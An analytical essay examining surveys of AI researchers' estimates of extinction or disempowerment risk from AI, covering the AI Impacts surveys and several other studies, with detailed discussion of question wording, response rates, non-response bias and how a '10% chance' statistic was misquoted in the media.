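In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. On average, they assigned a 52% probability to the two good outcomes combined, 21% to the neutral outcome and 27% to the two bad outcomes combined.

But most of these people were not confident. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. The usual division of experts into "doomers" and optimists doesn't describe this group well, because many would count as both.

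The researchers gave similarly mixed answers to other questions. Although 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. Respondents also rated how likely it was that some AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median answer was below an even chance only for taking actions to gain power, the trait on which Carlsmith's argument depends. A researcher who doubts that AI systems will seek power can still worry about extinction by some other route, such as an engineered virus.

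### Seventy years' difference from a change of words

The questions about timing provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. The organizers asked some respondents when HLMI, which is defined by tasks, would be feasible, and others when "full automation of labor" would be, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation not until 2116. The two should be nearly the same event, because a job is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every job.

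| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The gap between the answers to the two questions has been more than sixty years in every survey. Grace wrote in a summary of the 2023 results for AI Impacts that the questions "as always" got very different answers. The organizers don't know why. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the other question had also just made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that machines could take over. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate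 may have made their forecasts later. Respondents may also have been picturing real workplaces, with their unions and regulators, although the question told them to consider feasibility, not adoption.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation look more reasonable than it is. It defines HLMI as AI that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person, which would be much easier than full automation, but the survey respondents saw a different definition.

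A second experiment varied the direction of the question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs should give equivalent answers either way. For example, a person who expects a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years should give more than 50% for 20 years.

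In the 2023 survey, some respondents were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a given chance of existing, and their answers put a 50% chance at 17 years, around 2040. Others were asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance at 34 years, around 2057. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Listing 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest to respondents that HLMI is decades away, and many people are reluctant to give a high probability to anything so dramatic.

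The 2047 date combines both groups' answers. The organizers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year, then average the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047. This isn't the same as finding the date by which half of researchers expect HLMI to exist. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

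A writer could cite 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from one survey as the year by which AI researchers give a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at everything. Each would be an accurate quotation if the writer said which question it came from. The 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 is more trustworthy than the date itself, because the wording stayed the same. The drop was also too large to explain by chance among respondents who filled in years.

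### The 85% who did not answer

Critics often object that the respondents may be unusually worried about AI. Grace replies that the survey's 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but researchers could expect something like 10% from a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. This is a fair defense of the team's effort, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

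In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Since 15% of the people reached responded, this group was about 9% of everyone reached (0.15 × 0.58). For the median of everyone to be at least 5%, roughly 49% of non-respondents would also have to give at least a 5% chance, which would add the other 41 percentage points. The median would therefore stay at or above 5% even if non-respondents were slightly less worried than respondents, as long as they weren't much less worried.

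Grace thinks the difference is small for several reasons. One is that people who disliked the questions could have quit, but 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third.

This reply works less well for 2022, when only 73% finished the survey. Grace tests the 2023 result by assuming that everyone who dropped out was among the least worried people in the sample, and the median stays at 5%. The same test on the 2022 impact question, which 559 of 738 people answered, would move the median down to about the 34th percentile of the recorded answers, which could easily be below 5%. There is no particular reason to believe that the people who dropped out were all the least worried.

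The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who didn't respond. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Women tended to give less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. Respondents from industry and academia had the same median answer on the extinction questions, 5%. People with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and the median among those who did was 10%, so a representative sample might have been slightly more worried about extinction.

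Researchers with more years in the field were somewhat less likely to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share was 54% among those with at least five years, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty, which puts the median for the most experienced group slightly below 5%. The drop is modest, and the most experienced researchers hardly dismiss the risk, but it qualifies the organizers' finding that seniority had little effect. That finding does hold for citations. Among researchers with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least 5%, about the same as everyone else.

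Grace's best argument against selection bias is that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median on the extinction questions as the whole sample, 5%. These respondents said they had given the subject "very little" thought, for which the example was not being able to remember thinking about it, or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they cared strongly about preventing extinction. Only 10% of all respondents chose "a great deal".

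The answers about the pace of progress also support Grace. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 38% of respondents wanted it faster and 35% wanted it slower, including only 5% who chose "much slower". If the sample had been full of committed campaigners against AI risk, the answers would probably have been different.

This rebuts the claim that activists produced the 5%. It doesn't rule out every bias, since respondents with little interest in the subject may still differ from people who ignored the email. The respondents who provide the best evidence that the sample is fair had also thought least about the question, and many of them must have made up a number on the spot.

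Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median on the extinction questions, 9%. This could mean that reflection makes people more worried, or that worried people reflect more, and the survey can't tell which. (An appendix table reports that 71% of this group gave more than 10% to extremely bad outcomes. Another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more. If both describe the same group, they can't both be right, so it is safer not to use the 71%.)

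### Leading questions and the people who asked them

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". On this view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats extinction as a serious possibility, which the answers then seem to confirm.

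Grace answers that critics misunderstand the survey's contents. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. The results also show that respondents could resist being steered toward worrying about extinction. When they rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. The scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh by share of "extreme" ratings.

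Dietterich's criticism still applies to the four questions on the worst outcomes. All of them mention human extinction, so the survey can't show how many researchers would have brought it up themselves, or what number they would have given for "extremely bad" outcomes if the example had been milder. The control question also shows that suggesting a cause can raise the answers. The results are good evidence that most researchers don't dismiss extinction when asked about it, but not that they spend much time worrying about it.

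Dietterich's refusal is also an example of the bias in the previous criticism, since he is a skeptic who declined because of the questions. Grace knows of a few such cases. In 2024 the team asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Twelve replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the effects they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace takes this as a hint that about 10% of non-respondents might have similar motives, though she thinks the true figure is probably lower. Even 10% would not change the result much. If all of them would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, about 53% of the whole population would still put it at 5% or more.

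A related complaint is about who runs and funds the surveys. AI Impacts has ties to people who work on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on that risk, paid for the surveys. Researchers who recognized these names might have guessed the topic despite the vague invitation.

In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Each combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before the reminders. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation also varied. The 2016 survey is better evidence on whether the sender's reputation skewed the results, because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then and the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes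 was already 5%.

Grace says that funding for this sort of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on paying respondents to reduce bias while secretly trying to create it. The team registered its plan for the 2023 survey in advance and has published the questions and anonymized answers, so skeptics could check the results. The organizers' interests probably explain why there are so many questions about extinction, but they don't explain the answers well.

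### Researchers as forecasters

The last major criticism is that knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. Grace and her colleagues agree, warning in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their participants are not forecasting experts and citing research in which specialists predicted poorly even within their own subjects. Answers that shift by decades when a question is reworded can't be very accurate, and respondents disagreed so widely that most of them must be wrong about many things.

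A more specific criticism is that people who type "5%" may mean a tiny probability. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

Grace doubts that this explains the survey's results. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or much more, and it is unlikely that all of them were trying to express a very small number. She is probably right that most respondents don't believe the risk is negligible, but the experiment shows that untrained people can have very unstable opinions about unlikely events. AI researchers are more comfortable with numbers than most people, which may help, but measuring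 how much would require testing the "1 in X" format on them.

AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated assumptions of whoever is in charge. Grace still advises treating the numbers as rough estimates, and sees them more as a reason to study the problem than to act on the exact figures.

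The first of these reasons is much stronger than the second. A large, careful survey can show whether researchers take the risk seriously, even if their opinions are wrong, but it is little help in determining whether the risk is really about 5%. Averaging the answers can cancel out individual errors if people err in different directions, but not if they all share a mistake.

Grace also points out that the answers don't show how likely researchers think extinction alone is. Three of the four questions combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, and the fourth includes it only as an example of something extremely bad. A researcher who answered 10% might have put 9% on people losing control of their future and 1% on everyone dying. Some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind, and Grace suspects that literal extinction made up a small part of the total. The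 survey therefore supports the statement that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to "extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment", but not the shorter version most people remember, that the median researcher gave a 5% chance to human extinction.

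## Other surveys that asked different people or different questions

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment, because the UCL team asked for researchers' biggest worry rather than a probability. Other surveys differ even more, in both the people and the questions they asked.

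### One worry each

The UCL team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), in March 2025. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues followed a year later with *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They had collected 43,325 papers from the AI sections of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before publication, and found 165,226 authors. They emailed a random 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment. This group is broader than AI Impacts' conference authors because it includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it.

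O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the UCL team analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people it invited. AI Impacts contrasts that 4.3% with its own 15%, but the 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. If both surveys count only people who reached the end, the rates are about 5% and 14%. AI Impacts also complains that the UCL team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and doesn't seem to have tried to measure non-response bias. The second complaint is more serious. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions probably don't represent the whole field.

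Of the respondents, 3,718 wrote about their greatest worry. The team tried sorting the answers with software but found the results unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and put each answer into up to three. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* having done most of this sorting, and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment.

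The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people, behind hype (5.1%).

The 3.4% depends on how the coders defined the category. Separate categories covered "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), and some of those answers could describe the same kind of future. One answer could fall into several categories, so the share of people who mentioned at least one of the three is somewhere between 4.0% and 8.4%, a small minority in either case.

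O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, which fits badly with that conclusion. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have been thinking of a modest form of it. A researcher can also expect very powerful AI and still worry most about who will misuse it.

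### Why both answers can be truthful

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction, and is certain that it is already spreading false news. She could honestly name misinformation as her greatest worry and still answer "5%" when asked for the probability of extinction. In principle, every researcher could give extinction a 5% chance without any of them naming it as their top worry. But someone who thinks the chance is only 1% might still worry about extinction most because so much would be lost.

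Answers in the UCL survey depended heavily on the question format. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% chose misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew (2025). When they had to write down one worry, 8.8% mentioned it. The 8.8% clearly doesn't mean that most AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation. Karanam's article makes this mistake about extinction in its headline, which asks whether researchers are concerned and answers, "Our survey suggests not". The body of the article says more carefully that 3% were *most* worried about it.

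The two groups of researchers may have had similar views. AI Impacts' respondents also rated false information highest when asked how much concern various scenarios deserved.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast, as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their open question doesn't mention extinction, so it avoids the problem Dietterich raised, and the answers are better evidence of what researchers think about unprompted. But they reveal almost nothing about how likely researchers think extinction is. Policymakers who want to know whether researchers dismiss the possibility need a question that asks about it directly.

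### Field's two clusters of belief

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports on a survey answered by 111 of the 1,090 people invited (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, some of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Despite its title, the paper reports no probabilities of doom from them.

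Field found that certain beliefs tended to go together, and describes two clusters.

- **AI as a controllable tool.** Future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. People with these beliefs tended to want AGI sooner.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

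Field's clusters are best understood as the two ends of a range, with many people between them. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) looked more formally for opposing camps among language-processing researchers. The strongest pattern they found explained less than 12% of the variation in people's answers and backgrounds.

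### Whether knowledge produces concern

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" the term, which misreports the result.)

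Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Only about 25 respondents were familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those, 15%, or about four people, thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

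Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people who were already worried read the research. Safety researchers, for example, know the vocabulary from their work, and many of them presumably chose that work because they were worried. Field's average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. In such a small sample, seven people with views like these could produce a good part of the correlation, and Field doesn't report what it would be without them.

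A third possibility is that something else affects both how much people worry about AGI and how much they read about it. For example, someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to do either.

Respondents may also know an argument without knowing the term for it. About half (51%) agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 14% of the sample must therefore have believed this with little or no familiarity with the term. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could reverse Field's explanation and argue that they worry because they know less about how the systems work. The survey doesn't favor either explanation.

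The study's best test was an experiment in which Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings about technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Random assignment meant that people who were already worried couldn't choose to read the warnings.

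After the readings, opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Texts with very different contents had similar effects. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that skeptics would change their minds if someone explained the problem to them. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the texts took less than five minutes to read. Months of study might still change people's minds.

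The median was higher among AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, but as with Field's correlation, it is unclear whether the thinking or the concern came first. Finding out would require measuring people's concern before they encounter the arguments and again years later, which is more practical in a continuing panel than in a one-time survey.

### "At least as bad as an all-out nuclear war"

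Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They analyzed answers from 327 people who had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

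People with very different probabilities in mind could all agree with the statement, because "plausible" is a much weaker word than "likely". The statement also doesn't mention extinction, and a nuclear war need not be an existential catastrophe. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of AI researchers expect AI to destroy civilization.

The statement doesn't require loss of control either. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary of the results, respondents interpreted it in many ways, including as covering AI systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and cause weapons launches. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Michael and colleagues infer that more researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI than the 36% who agreed. Other respondents objected to the idea that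 AI makes "decisions", since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system.

The sample was not very representative. Among respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Agreement also varied between groups, with 46% of women and 53% of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority thinking such a catastrophe plausible. A different mix of respondents could therefore have changed the 36% figure by several points.

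Still, 87% of these researchers expected their field's future impact to be good on the whole, and 23% expected this but also thought a catastrophe was plausible.

### Asking people who work on the risk

People who work to prevent catastrophes gave much higher probabilities than AI researchers did. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that work, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey.

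The question did not mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. AI probably accounts for most of it, given who was answering, but the figure is not the group's estimate of the risk from AI alone.

The respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Someone reading the question literally might count that future as extinction.

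The median is high mainly because of selection. Few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible, and most of this group had decided the danger was serious before they were invited. One critic argued that the organizers had also favored people with a particular outlook and had given them memos promoting some of its conclusions. An organizer agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested, partly because many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The 25% figure may still be right, and these people have thought about the question more than most AI researchers have. But we can't tell from the survey how much of their worry comes from understanding the problem and how much from the way the group was selected.

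*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of 272 people from 37 countries with experience of identifying or managing harms from AI. The researchers could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of the people who received them (20%) took part. The other participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks, so there is no overall response rate.

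The team ran a three-round Delphi survey between September and November 2025. Experts answered anonymously, saw the group's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own answers. For each risk in their areas of expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments take no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. The figure for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was about 17%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, those two figures fell to 12% and 9%.

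These estimates describe a much less severe event than AI Impacts' 5% does, although they look much more alarming and cover only five years. Here, an outcome counts as "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or a comparable harm to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. The world could lose $100 billion without anyone dying or humans losing any control. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

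The figures are also means rather than medians, and they come from people rating the dangers they specialize in. The 18 probabilities can't be combined into the probability of at least one catastrophe, because the experts didn't estimate that and many of the disasters would overlap.

The experts still disagreed about the worst outcomes after three rounds of discussion. Their typical severity ratings were close together, around a level that includes up to 99 deaths, but they gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. Two people can agree that a risk will most likely cause moderate harm while one gives a 2% chance of disaster and the other 40%. The experts disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. Extinction is the most extreme and least familiar outcome, so there is little reason to expect that sharing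 arguments would settle disagreements about it.

The study also supports distinguishing worry from estimated harm. When the experts each chose the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth out of 24, but it ranked twentieth for severity. Part of the gap may arise because all the experts chose their top concerns, while only those with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity.

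No two of these five surveys put the same question to the same kind of people, so a quoted result needs both details beside it:

| Survey | Population | Question | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 4.3% analyzed, 7.6% started | 3.4% of written answers mentioned existential risk |
| Field | 111 AI experts, including some safety researchers | Agreement with nine statements | About 10% | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% say the risks are overstated |
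| Michael and colleagues | 327 language-processing researchers | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | About 5% | 36% agree |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 leaders in work on existential risk | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Not published | Median 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | Probability of catastrophic harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | 20% of tracked invitations | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks |

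## Tracing a secondhand claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction

People often repeat one statistic from the AI Impacts surveys, usually without saying what the question was or who answered it. In early 2023, in a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct because they can't control AI. Newspapers and magazines soon printed versions of the claim. Critics called it false, often arguing that only 4% of the researchers had answered the question.

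Harris and Raskin overstated the result. But the 4% rebuttal is based on a misunderstanding of how the survey worked, and a more careful version of the claim is fairly well supported.

### Words lost at the source

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which ran in the summer of 2022. In it, AI Impacts asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Among the 162 who received this question and answered it, the median answer was 10%.

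The organizers were the first to shorten the question. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which announced the results on August 4, described two new questions "about human extinction explicitly" and mentioned disempowerment only in the footnotes. The results page prints the question in full, but under the heading "Extinction from human failure to control AI". A reader who skimmed either page could easily have thought the question was only about extinction.

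This result is also easy to confuse with another from the same survey. When 559 respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 48% of them gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 25% gave it 0%. Roughly half the respondents gave 10% or more in both results, but the first concerned losing control of AI, while the second covered extremely bad outcomes from any cause connected with AI.

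### How the wording changed

Harris introduced the figure as "a stat that took me by surprise". He compared it to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will go down with everyone aboard. Soon afterward he said the talk was not about "the AGI apocalypse". Raskin explained that this meant AI that becomes smarter than people, improves itself and carries out a badly worded wish with disastrous results. He called it a real concern, but the talk was mostly about companies releasing chatbots and image generators too quickly. The audience therefore heard a statistic about future advanced AI as an argument about products already on sale.

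Harris and Raskin repeated the claim in a *New York Times* op-ed with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objects to the op-ed's reference to "over 700 top academics". About 700 people took the survey, but most of them never saw this question. "Top academics" also overstates the standing of the respondents, who qualified by having a paper at one of two conferences and some of whom were still students. The op-ed did keep the survey's words about disempowerment, in parentheses.

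In a *Time* passage that Sundin quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that half of the field's researchers saw "at least a 10% chance" that AI would wipe out humanity. This version leaves out disempowerment and the cause, humans' inability to control AI. Without the cause, it describes the survey's more general question about AI. That question had a median of 5%, so fewer than half of the 149 people who answered it can have said 10% or more. Logically, anyone who gives 10% to a catastrophe from losing control of AI must give at least 10% to one from AI of any kind, but the people who got the general question gave lower answers.

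NBC's Lester Holt was more careful. In an interview transcribed in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that "nearly half" of the AI researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This closely matches the 48% result, and Holt both mentioned a survey and presented extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

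Harris posted his shortest version of the claim on Twitter. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, he paired a picture of a crashed airplane with the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES."

| Version | Whose answer | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, control question | Median of 162 respondents | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, through inability to control AI |
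| Harris and Raskin's talk | Half of AI researchers | 10% or more | Extinction, through inability to control AI |
| Harris on Twitter | "50%" | 10% | "EVERYONE DIES" |
| Tegmark in *Time* | Half of AI researchers | At least 10% | Extinction caused by AI |
| Holt on NBC | Nearly half of AI researchers in a survey | At least 10% | "Extremely bad outcome like human extinction" |

The tweet is the only version that both exaggerates the outcome, since people can survive disempowerment, and understates the probability, since it leaves out "or greater".

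### From a median to "half"

AI Impacts published a median for the control question in 2022, not the share of people who answered 10% or more. Harris's "half" is still a fair inference, because a median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents answered 10% or more.

Critics then turned the share into a number of people. Sundin writes that 81 of the 162 saw a risk of 10% or higher, and Techdirt quotes the same number from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. That number was probably calculated as half of 162 rather than counted. With 162 answers in order, the median is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd. Exactly 81 people could have answered 10% or more only if those two answers were on opposite sides of 10%, such as 8% and 12%. Most people give round numbers, so both answers were much more likely to be 10%. In that case at least 82 people answered 10% or more, and the true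 number could be much higher.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* uses both "at least 10%" and "greater than 10%" when reporting shares from the 2023 survey, but only "at least" fits the medians. The difference matters because respondents tend to give round numbers, so many may have answered exactly 10%. AI Impacts has put the anonymized answers to both surveys online, so a writer who needs the exact share can calculate it from them.

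### The claim that only 4% answered

Sundin's main objection is that AI Impacts sent the survey to 4,271 people and only 162 answered this question, "a response rate of 4 percent". He adds that even among the 738 people who took the survey, only 22 percent answered it.

The arithmetic is right, but neither figure is a response rate for the question. A response rate is the share of the people asked who answered. Since AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, most of the 738 never had the chance to answer this one. If a teacher gives one essay topic to a quarter of the class, nobody says that the other three-quarters failed to hand it in. (People who had taken an earlier survey got the same questions as before, but the organizers had originally chosen those at random too.)

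Asking fewer people makes the result less precise. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, the true share is within roughly two standard errors of the observed one. Here *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 162, so the standard error is 0.039 and the margin is just under 8 percentage points. The true share among researchers of the kind who take such surveys was therefore probably between 42% and 58%. Asking all 738 would have reduced the margin to just under 4 points, which would hardly have changed the conclusion.

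Techdirt also calls it "quite a stretch" to go from 81 people to half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. The step is weak mainly because nobody drew a random sample of the whole field. The field's size has almost no effect on the margin of error, so a random sample of 162 would represent 400,000 researchers about as well as it would represent 4,000.

### The people who did not reply

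The 3,533 people who didn't reply are a bigger problem than the 576 who replied but didn't answer this question. Those who didn't reply either never saw the email or chose not to take part, perhaps for reasons connected with their opinions.

Suppose half of all 738 respondents would have answered 10% or more to the control question. They would make up about 9% of everyone contacted. The share for the whole group depends on the missing 83%:

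| Share of non-respondents who would say 10% or more | Share of everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 20% | 25% |

The 8-point margin doesn't cover this uncertainty, and a larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't reduce it. AI Impacts' later checks found only modest differences between people who responded and people who didn't, which makes the bottom row look unlikely. But those checks come from 2023 and can't rule out a moderate bias in 2022.

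People also ignore surveys for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who criticized the statistic), told Scientific American that she didn't respond to her invitation to the 2023 survey because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that such surveys attract more junior people, who get less email or are keen to be heard. This would raise the figure only if junior researchers are more worried, and in 2023 they were only slightly more worried.

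Also, only 536 of the 738 people who began the 2022 survey finished it. The extinction questions came near the end of the 2023 survey, and if they came equally late in 2022, many people may have left before reaching them. The share answering 10% or more would fall from 50% to 36% if all 202 who left would have answered below 10%, and rise to 64% if they would all have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is likely, since people abandon surveys because they are bored or busy, not only because they disagree with the questions.

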